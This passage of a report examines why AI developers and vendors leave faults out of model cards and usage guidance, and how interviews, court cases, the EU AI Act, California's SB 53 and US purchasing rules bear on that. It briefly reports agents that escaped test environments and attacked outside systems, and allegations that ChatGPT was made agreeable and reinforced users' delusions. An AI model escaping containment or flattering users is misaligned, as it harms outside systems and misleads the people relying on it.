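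### How both accounts can be true

Reuel and colleagues mostly asked people who test models why reporting had declined, while Tang and colleagues asked developers, many of them working on small projects, how they write their documents. Some developers both found documentation difficult and were reluctant to disclose faults. One told Tang and colleagues that bias was "way too hard" to document, and asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". This person adapted models for research, so even people without a product to sell can be reluctant to list faults.

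An employee of a start-up thought it was technically possible to measure bias or invented facts, but said the company was focusing first on efficiency, which it could market. Developers are unlikely to try hard to measure a fault when it is difficult to measure and they don't want to publish the result. A developer at another company accused competitors of something closer to deliberate selection, saying that some published only the score from the more lenient way of marking a test of how well models follow instructions.

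Uncertainty also depends on money. The developer who used FairFace had help from the employer's ethics team, which tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content and helped write the section on risks, the only section the developers hadn't written themselves. A large company can hire people who know how to measure bias, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for OpenAI than for a student.

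| Omission | Better explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy figures that a company used to publish | Incentives | The company has already shown that it can produce them |
| Bias results that a company used to publish | Incentives, at least in part | The company has run such tests, though its staff may no longer trust them |
| How often a small developer's model invents facts | Uncertainty | The developer may have no suitable test or nobody trained to run one |
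| How well a general model works in one hospital | Uncertainty | The developer can't foresee every use, and the hospital may be better placed to test it |
| Specific risks, replaced by a standard disclaimer | Both | The developer may not know the risks and may also fear being blamed for them |

### Vendors who treat a questionnaire as an advertisement

Both teams mainly interviewed people who build or test models. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who sell or buy finished products, nine from vendors and ten from the public sector. The interviews were about the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete the form and keeps a public registry of the answers.

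Public officials often wanted evidence that a product was good enough to buy, while vendors often wanted publicity. A marketing lead hoped to "showcase what differentiates" the company's product, and the owner of a one-person firm wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the form. The completed forms reflect this. Of the 39 that Kuehnert and colleagues examined, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for. One answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it took to write reports, which doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

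The vendors defended their secrecy mainly by citing competition. The owner of the one-person firm feared that public-records laws could put a vendor's answers "right into your competitor's hands", and another vendor refused to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Competition is a weaker excuse for withholding an error rate, which wouldn't help a rival copy the product. Some vendors had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and couldn't describe training data that the original developer had never disclosed to them, but they could still have tested their own products.

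Vendors sometimes had a commercial interest in openness. The same owner who worried about competitors found that sharing more with state and local governments brought better opportunities. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could, though imperfectly, because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. A buyer with that kind of relationship may learn things that never appear in a public document, but a small clinic buying a standard subscription probably won't.

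Kuehnert and colleagues did the study with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its work, so they had some reason to defend the form. They still advised the coalition not to certify products based only on vendors' answers, and suggested using the form to start a conversation.

### The lawyers and marketers nobody interviewed

The marketing lead was an exception. Reuel and colleagues list no lawyer or marketer among their ten interviewees, and Tang and colleagues spoke only to developers. Some of those developers mentioned other people who influence what a company publishes. One consulted the company's legal advisers about possible misuse, and another needed a vice-president's approval to publish a dataset. If a lawyer deletes a warning, the engineer who drafted it may never learn why.

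Anonymity probably made the interviewees franker, but it also prevents anyone outside the research team from checking their accounts, for example by comparing the remark about downplaying bias with that company's system card. People also explain their decisions after the fact and, like the doctors at the drug companies' symposia, may not know what influenced them. "It was too hard to measure" is a more comfortable explanation than "it would have hurt sales", so an admission that makes the speaker's company look bad deserves somewhat more weight than an excuse. But a handful of admissions can't show how common the practice is.

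### Whether buyers ask for the documents and understand them

Buyers can't learn much from documents they don't request. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with employees of seven US local governments. These governments acquired most of their AI without a formal call for bids, for example through free subscriptions, small purchases on a government card or donations. In many cities, these acquisitions also bypassed the usual checks. Vendors often didn't volunteer basic information, and one team bought a chatbot without ever discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

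Asking vendors for performance figures didn't always help. A privacy specialist said that her department requested a standard statistical measure but didn't know what counted as a good result. Vendors used their own private test data, which made their products hard to compare. One city received no performance results from the vendor of a gunshot detection system, so its staff had to devise their own way to check the system.

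Some buyers did reject vendors for withholding information. One IT director refused to buy a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She could refuse because her city required a review of AI purchases and considered that answer unacceptable. Elsewhere, reviewers had no power to stop a sale, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

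A vendor's candour could be useful when a city was able to act on it. After one drone vendor disclosed the limits of its system, the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate.

### Readers who trust their own tests more

Technical readers seem to treat developers' scores with caution. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight working on products, eight in research and three in policy, about benchmarks, the standard tests whose results developers publish when they release a model. A poor score could rule a model out, but product and policy staff rarely chose a model because of a good one. One software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. Many interviewees ran their own tests or tried the models by hand. A researcher in medical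 AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in a clinic.

This caution limits the harm a flattering score can do. But many of these people build or test AI for a living, unlike the staff of a school or small clinic.

Clinicians want different information from what a model card usually provides. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants saw descriptions of the same model in three formats: a model card, a reporting checklist for academic papers, and "Model Facts", a short sheet inspired by the fact boxes that explain medicines to patients. They liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most.

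The clinicians wanted to know which patients the developer had used to train the model and which it had excluded, so they could judge whether the model suited the patient in front of them. Several found the area under the curve, the measure Epic published for its sepsis model, hard to apply, and preferred to hear about false positives and false negatives. Interviewees in a European study, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, also asked about training data, as well as a tool's limitations and possible misuse.

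Many of the Dutch clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model, and thought people would skip or forget disclaimers. The study recorded what people said about sample documents, not what they read at work, where readership may well be lower. All eight clinicians worked at academic or specialist centres and had used AI before. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 people, and eight declined because they had no time.

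Hospitals don't always make up for this with their own tests. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, cites a finding that hospitals used models from their records vendor but only 44 percent checked for bias locally. The rest had to rely on the vendor's assurances about bias, if there were any.

The AI experts in the Dutch study admitted that developers often fill in the sections on limitations too vaguely. They said that a developer without clinical training can't easily tell which limits matter, and recommended writing those sections with clinicians. Some also wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope or show a warning. Clinicians were divided on this. They already see too many pop-ups, and one objected to a strict age limit because some 72-year-old patients are fitter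 than some patients in their sixties.

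## What court cases and investigations reveal

Legal cases could show what a developer knew when it wrote its guidance, because an interviewee can decline to answer a question but a company usually has to comply with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. So far they have revealed much less. Two US cases over accuracy claims were settled without a trial, and the largest cases, against OpenAI, are still open.

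### The error rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises a patient's condition and treatment from the medical record. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces over its claims about how rarely the summaries contained made-up information.

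According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces Technologies advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of under 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of under 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. An invented detail counts toward these rates only if someone classes it as critical or severe, and Pieces acknowledged that the industry had no standard way of doing that. A hospital that didn't know Pieces' criteria couldn't tell whether, for example, a wrong date for an operation would count.

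The claimed rate also varied. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate under 0.1 percent, 100 times the rate that Texas later objected to.

| Claim | Equivalent per million summaries |
|---|---|
| Company announcement, August 2023: severe hallucination rate under 0.1 percent | Fewer than 1,000 severe errors |
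| D Magazine, citing Pieces: 0.1 percent of summaries have errors | About 1,000 errors of any kind |
| Advertising quoted by Texas: severe hallucination rate under 1 per 100,000 | Fewer than 10 severe errors |
| Chief executive's forecast, August 2023: under 1 in a million | Less than one severe error |

The software may have improved, since the chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. Someone may also have misread a decimal. Pieces gave the rate at the top of its 2023 announcement as "<.001", or less than 0.1 percent, and adding a percent sign to the original figure would make it 100 times smaller. Neither explanation is proven. The magazine's version also dropped the qualifier "severe", which made the claim much stronger.

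A customer would struggle to check a rate this low. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hospital that read 100,000 summaries would still have a 37 percent chance of finding no severe error. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was lower than that, it would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had far more summaries to sample than any one hospital, but it would have had to review just as many to reach the same confidence, so customers needed to know how it had arrived at its figure.

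### What Texas alleged and what Pieces accepted

In its press release, the Texas Attorney General's Office said its investigation had found "deceptive claims" about accuracy. Further down, it made the much weaker claim that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The state didn't give its own error rate, so nobody outside the case can tell whether Pieces was wrong by a little or by a factor of a thousand.

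Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its figure and paid no penalty. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal, reported in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it accused the state of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said covered only hallucination rates and did not mention the products' safety.

It did accept new duties for five years, though it can ask the state to end them after one. When Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must now explain clearly what the measure means and how it calculated the result. It must also give customers documents that cover:

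- the types of data and models behind the product
- the product's intended purpose and uses
- known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients and clinicians
- misuses that make errors or harm more likely

That is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues wanted from a model card, except that here a state can enforce it. Under Texas law, this kind of agreement, an assurance of voluntary compliance, is not an admission. But if the company later breaks it, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which proves the state's case unless the company rebuts it. The state can also reopen the matter at any time, and an assurance generally leaves individuals free to sue, according to Texas.Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*.

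Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and launched a product that connects clinical notes to reimbursement in near real time. The assurance names Pieces' successors, so the sale shouldn't have ended the company's duties under it. If Smarter Technologies takes those duties seriously, its list of known risks should include overbilling.

In the company's favour, Pieces said in 2023 that it guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract, which is close to the kind of warranty that economists regard as a substitute for proof. Its risk depended on what it had to pay when it missed the target and on who decided which errors were severe. If Pieces made that decision, the guarantee may have cost it very little.

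Some of the buyers had conflicts of interest too. About a week before the settlement, Pieces announced $25 million in new funding, and two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, were prominent among the investors. A hospital group that owns part of its supplier has a reason to overlook a doubtful figure, although it may also be able to ask harder questions in private.

The company's other marketing follows the pattern the theory predicts. In a case study on the American Hospital Association's website, Pieces (2024) reported that its predictions of imminent discharge were right 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.5 percent for the hospital's manual process. The case study didn't give a hallucination rate or mention any limitations. Few people expect a case study to list faults, but an executive might well read only the case study.

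### The "98 percent" detector

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices false advertising, has brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A school or publisher might use such a tool to check submissions. Workado advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

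The FTC also alleged that Workado had misdescribed how it built its tool. Workado claimed to have used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the agency said the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The claimed 98 percent accuracy may have been closer to the truth for academic essays. Epic's sepsis score had a similar weakness, because Epic measured its performance under conditions different from those its customers cared about.

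US advertising law makes such cases easier to bring than fraud charges. The FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made it (Federal Register, 2025). To show that a claim was unsubstantiated, the FTC doesn't have to establish the true accuracy. A company can break the law by publishing a figure without good evidence for it, even if the figure later proves correct.

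Workado settled with the FTC, which approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note by the law firm FKKS. Under the order, the company may not make claims about the effectiveness of any AI detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order doesn't appear to have changed since, but such orders aren't necessarily permanent. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, as part of the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI.

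Neither settlement shows what the company's staff knew. A company may settle because the evidence against it is strong, or because a trial would cost more than compliance. For example, a small developer that would have to spend $2 million defending an accurate claim might sensibly accept some extra paperwork and no fine instead. The government also avoids the expense of proving its case and the risk of losing. Nobody cross-examines the engineers or publishes their test results, so both sides can keep describing the facts as they like, as Paxton and Pieces did.

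### Whisper, a warning that went unheeded

Pieces and Workado got into trouble for claiming their products were accurate. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, raises a different problem, because other companies went ahead despite OpenAI's warning. The evidence comes from researchers and journalists, and no court appears to have ruled on who was responsible.

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 for anyone to download and adapt. It disclosed in the model card that transcripts might include text that nobody had spoken, and it advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". Companies still built medical note-taking tools on it. The Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems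 had started using one such tool, made by Nabla, which now publishes a primer on model cards for healthcare leaders.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. In the spring of 2023, they ran it on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. To find inventions, they transcribed recordings more than once and checked the differences by hand. This method would miss an invention that Whisper repeated each time, so the true rate may have been higher.

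In roughly 1 percent of the recordings, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38 percent of these additions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or a false personal detail. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the others. Koenecke and colleagues linked the difference to pauses, which are longer and more common in the speech of people with aphasia. Patients who are in pain, confused or short of breath may also pause a lot.

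Even if only 1 percent of short clips contain invented text, a large share of longer conversations can be affected. If a medical visit consisted of 90 clips, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing invented text, about 60 percent of visits would have at least one such clip. This calculation shows why hospitals needed to know the error rate in their own setting, but it doesn't estimate that rate, because real visits differ from the example and the researchers didn't test Nabla's product, which used a version of Whisper adapted to medical speech.

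When Koenecke and colleagues reran the problem recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, they found far fewer fabrications. In March 2025 OpenAI released newer transcription models, which it described as more accurate than Whisper. But anyone who downloaded an old version can keep using it, and a hospital may not know which version its supplier runs.

### Who was at fault

OpenAI did better here than many developers. It disclosed at release that Whisper could invent text, and it discouraged risky uses. But it didn't say how often the model invented text or name medicine among the high-risk domains. A company could persuade itself that a draft note, which a doctor would review, wasn't a "decision-making context". From March 2023, OpenAI also sold access to Whisper as an online service, so it earned money from customers who built the model into products.

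Nabla had less excuse, since it was building a medical product and had the warning. It told the Associated Press that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to review the notes. But its software deleted the original recordings, for what the company called data safety reasons. Deleting them protects patients' privacy, which is a respectable motive, but it also prevents a doctor who doubts a sentence from listening to what the patient said. That weakens the review Nabla relies on to catch invented text.

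Hospitals bought a note-taking tool from Nabla, and nothing would have led a typical clinician to the model card of the speech recogniser inside it. The hospitals could have asked which model the tool used, but the interviews with city officials suggested that many buyers don't ask for such information.

The warning therefore did very little to protect patients. It mainly helped OpenAI, which could point to it if anyone complained, and companies such as Nabla could less easily plead ignorance. Because anyone could download the model, OpenAI also had few ways to enforce its advice. It could have done more through its paid service, for example by asking medical customers for test results before giving them access.

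### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC may provide much better evidence about what developers knew. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer. Its confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House, according to Ruberry's (2026) *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*.

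Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and let it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, learned from an unnamed source that each was more than 50 pages long. The agency is seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. It also plans to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

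Investigators who ask for both incident records and marketing can compare what a company knew with what it told customers at the time. METR made a similar comparison for Anthropic's risk reports, but only with material that Anthropic agreed to show it. The FTC doesn't need a company's consent, and it is asking about consumer protection, which is closer to everyday guidance than METR's work on catastrophic risks.

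The FTC's demand for documents is not an accusation, and as of early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have charged either company or published any findings. It may never publish what it collects, because it generally keeps such evidence confidential unless it sues.

The investigation could also discourage the openness it is meant to test. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. A developer that saw those reports lead to a 50-page demand might report fewer incidents. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk could count against it in court, and the investigation shows why. But a company that hid an incident would probably be in much more trouble if it later came out.

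The FTC also has interests of its own. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs a White House task force on AI, and the administration is fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. These interests don't make the investigation improper, but they are a reason to check any eventual complaint against its evidence, as one would a developer's model card.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits.

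The states accuse OpenAI of breaking laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The central allegation, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, is that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while it sped up its safety testing. The states also claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. The title of the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* emphasizes deception. The states also object to what they call "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

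They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures give reason to think the product has become safer, but a deception case depends on whether the company's earlier claims were accurate, which the measures don't settle.

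The states have their own reasons to sue. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, so the states have seen how much money such a case can bring in. No court appears to have ruled on their allegations yet.

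An earlier private case gives some idea of what lawsuits can bring out. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The same day, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote that it had learned this "over time", so it must have known before the parents sued. A school or a parent would want usage guidance to include this kind of specific limit, which affects how long a distressed teenager should be left talking to a chatbot.

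OpenAI then used its own guidance as a defence. In its answer to the suit that November, it denied causing the death and cited its terms of use, which required a parent's consent for users under 18 and told people not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information. Developers' contracts already limit what customers can recover, and this argument would let usage rules limit liability for injuries in a similar way. The states' theory could weaken that defence. US regulators have long held that a company can't correct a misleading advertisement in small print, so if ChatGPT's marketing gave a false impression of safety, the terms may not protect OpenAI.

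### Why legal cases give a skewed picture

Investigators look for wrongdoing, so their files can't be used to estimate how common it is. Suppose 1,000 AI products carry an accuracy claim, 20 of the claims are false, and regulators pursue ten of those. Every case on record would involve a false claim, even though 98 percent of the claims were true. Cases also tend to follow dramatic harm, such as a death or a break-in, so an attorney general is unlikely to sue if clinicians gradually stop checking their notes.

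In another respect, the cases make developers look better than they are, because it is easier to prove that a published number is wrong than that a company should have published one. Texas could challenge Pieces because Pieces had advertised an error rate. Microsoft gives no error rate for Dragon Copilot, so regulators have no figure to dispute. The law covers some omissions, especially those that make another statement misleading, but a lawyer who has read about Pieces and Workado could reasonably advise a client to delete the number and keep the general warning.

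## Whether laws, purchasing rules and audits change what developers write

A developer can delete an unflattering error rate unless someone requires it to publish one. The European Union will require accuracy figures for many AI systems, but not before December 2027. Current rules in California and in US federal purchasing mostly require documents that large developers already write. Outside criticism has led at least one developer to change its advice to customers, but testers often depend on access or money from the companies they test.

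### Instructions for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places its strictest information duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 13, whose current text the European Commission publishes, the developer must give deployers "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for use. These must include:

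- what the system is for
- how accurate deployers can expect it to be, how the developer measured this, and what could change it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
- how well it works for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- how people should oversee it

These requirements address both omissions and vague wording. If Dragon Copilot counted as high-risk, Microsoft would have to give hospitals an accuracy figure rather than only warn that accuracy "may vary".

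Developers can still meet a reporting requirement with a misleading number. Article 13 doesn't specify a measure of accuracy, and the European technical standards that might have specified one are late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Epic might have satisfied such a rule with the flattering score for its first sepsis model. The words "when appropriate" also let a developer decide, at least at first, whether to report error rates for different accents.

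It isn't clear that a note-taking tool would count as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027.

Most developers of Annex III systems will also judge their own compliance. The European Union's 2026 amendments list the kinds of system that outside assessors can apply to assess, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric ones, such as those that identify people at a distance or recognise emotions. An employer that buys hiring software will therefore receive instructions that the developer both wrote and judged complete, though a regulator can examine them later.

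### The dates now in force

The EU postponed the high-risk duties a few days before the first of them would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with until August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |
| Instructions for use, and the duty to follow them, for Annex III uses such as hiring (Articles 13 and 26) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
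| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without receiving Article 13 instructions. Many AI products change so often that they will soon lose this exemption, but the exemption still gives developers some reason to release a product before the deadline. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

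Enforcement may take longer still. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the amended Act, several countries hadn't yet appointed the authorities that will supervise these systems.

### A duty to follow the developer's instructions

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also use and monitor each system according to the developer's instructions. This makes the instructions part of the deployer's legal duties, so the developer's conflict of interest becomes more serious.

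Usage instructions can make the deployer responsible for catching errors. Suppose the instructions for a hospital's alert system require a nurse to review every alert, and the system raises 200 alerts a day that take three minutes each. Complying takes ten hours of nursing time a day, and if the hospital skips some alerts and a patient is harmed, the developer can point to the instructions. The developer has little to lose by writing such a demanding instruction unless buyers notice how much the staffing would cost.

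The Act limits this in two ways. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff when they carry out the oversight measures the developer describes. And if a deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform both the supplier and the authorities. Following the instructions is therefore not a complete defence for a hospital, and a regulator may contact a developer whose instructions are bad.

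That safeguard depends on someone noticing the problem. A hospital that monitors a system by following its instructions may not look for a risk the instructions omit. Deployers must also use the Article 13 information when they assess the effects on people's data, so a gap in that information can carry over into the hospital's own documents, much as Anthropic's advice carried over into Dartmouth's.

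Developers can also pass on responsibility through their usage policies. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must provide information to help it. But *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that this obligation does not apply if the original developer expressly ruled out such a change. Developers should be able to rule out uses their products can't handle, but the exception also encourages blanket bans, because one sentence in a usage policy can remove the duty to explain the system.

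### What a company learns about the model it builds on

Microsoft gives information to hospitals, but it also needs information about the OpenAI models in its own products. Article 53, which already applies, requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

The detailed list in Annex XII falls well short of that aim. It requires the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, licence and input formats, and information about the training and test data. It has no item for known risks, error rates or test results. A developer could therefore complete the list without naming any faults, although hiding a serious limitation could still break the general duty.

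Developers must keep the results of their evaluations and show them to the EU's AI Office if it asks. A company building a medical product on the model has no such clear right to the results, so it has to argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without them.

The Act lets developers protect trade secrets, and it exempts those that release a model under a free and open-source licence from providing this information, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Small companies that build on free models may therefore receive the least help, although they can test a downloaded model as much as they like.

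In July 2026 the Commission opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), through which companies can report a model developer that withholds required information. They can't complain anonymously, although the Commission promises to keep complaints confidential. A start-up that depends on one developer's model may hesitate to report that developer. Hospitals can't use this channel unless they build their own AI systems.

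### California's ban on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in autumn 2025, covers only the developers of the most powerful models and concerns catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and, with each new model, report the results of their assessments and whether outside evaluators took part. They can do this in an ordinary system card or model card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company that already publishes a thorough system card may have to change very little.

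The law also bans "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). A California Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added this exemption during the bill's passage and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Winshell (2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

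A ban on false statements can encourage companies to omit information. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies now have an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because silence is legally safer. The objection is strong for interviews and blog posts but weaker for system cards, because the law requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk.

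Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that its author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. From 2027 California will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so customers won't be able to tell whose model failed.

California's SB 53 offers almost nothing to a hospital that wants to know how often a note-taking tool invents a symptom. An invented symptom can kill a patient without meeting the law's definition of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that also focus on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

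### What US agencies must ask for

Governments can also influence documents as customers. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told US federal agencies what to request when they buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Russell Vought runs the White House budget office, and officials usually call the memorandum M-26-04. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", so its purpose is to check that models are truthful and politically neutral. General safety is a side issue. Agencies must request at least four things:

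| Item | What the memorandum expects | Who supplies the content |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Appropriate and inappropriate uses | "Typically" the original developer |
| Model, system or data cards | Often a summary of training, identified risks and test scores | The developer |
| User resources | Tutorials, developer guides or similar help | The developer or seller |
| Feedback channel | A way to report outputs that break the neutrality and truthfulness rules | The seller, for whom a general inbox will do |

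This fixes the problem of agencies buying products without ever seeing the model card, which the interviews with city officials suggest happens often. It does much less about information missing from a document the agency does see. A model card can leave out error rates and still count as one, and the minimum list doesn't include any outside test.

Agencies can ask for more if they need it, such as the results and methods of bias tests, but the vendor ran those tests too. The longer list also mentions tools for comparing the outputs of different models, which an agency could use to run its own checks. The memorandum warns that agencies often buy AI through resellers, in which case the information they receive depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

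Agencies should write the requirements of memorandum M-26-04 into contracts as conditions of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor breaks them and refuses to fix the problem. Few hospitals have the bargaining power to demand such terms. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

US cities and states use the AI FactSheet to ask vendors directly about performance, a question that isn't on M-26-04's minimum list. Yet more than half of the completed forms that Kuehnert and colleagues examined gave no performance results. Such requests seem to work only when the buyer is prepared to reject an incomplete answer.

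### Making the documents agree with each other

The laws and purchasing rules so far still leave developers to write the guidance. Chae, Kim and colleagues propose making it harder for developers to be selective about what they include, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026). They focus on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

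In January 2026, researchers examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 75 percent of the models had some safety-related content, but only 21 percent had a usage policy. The search counted keywords, so a card could get credit for mentioning a risk that nobody had tested. Coverage depended mainly on which company wrote the card. A model's popularity made almost no difference, which suggests that customer demand alone hasn't produced fuller cards, at least among models that are already popular.

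Chae and colleagues propose combining three documents. A safety card would describe which other models had shaped a given model, what the developer tested and how the model failed. A standard usage policy would set out forbidden uses, and a licence would make that policy legally binding. Because 61 percent of the models carry permissive licences that grant broad rights to use them for any purpose, a separate policy may have no legal force. A binding licence might have let OpenAI enforce its advice against using Whisper in high-risk settings.

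Chae and colleagues concede that developers "may engage in selective disclosure" and call this a general problem with relying on information from companies. They answer that it is harder to keep up when the card, policy and licence all have to agree. This should catch contradictions, such as a card that warns against medical use when the policy allows it. But the same developer writes all three documents and can leave a risk out of all of them without creating a contradiction. Binding usage rules could also help developers pass responsibility to customers, since the licence would require customers to follow the policy without requiring the developer to test anything.

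The researchers also recommend outside audits, checks by the websites that host models, and tests run by the community. These address the conflict of interest more directly because someone other than the developer supplies the information. However, all of them would be voluntary, and a company with poor results has the least reason to take part. One of the researchers is affiliated with Naver, a Korean company that develops its own models, so the preference for self-regulation may be partly self-interested.

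### What an auditor needs before starting

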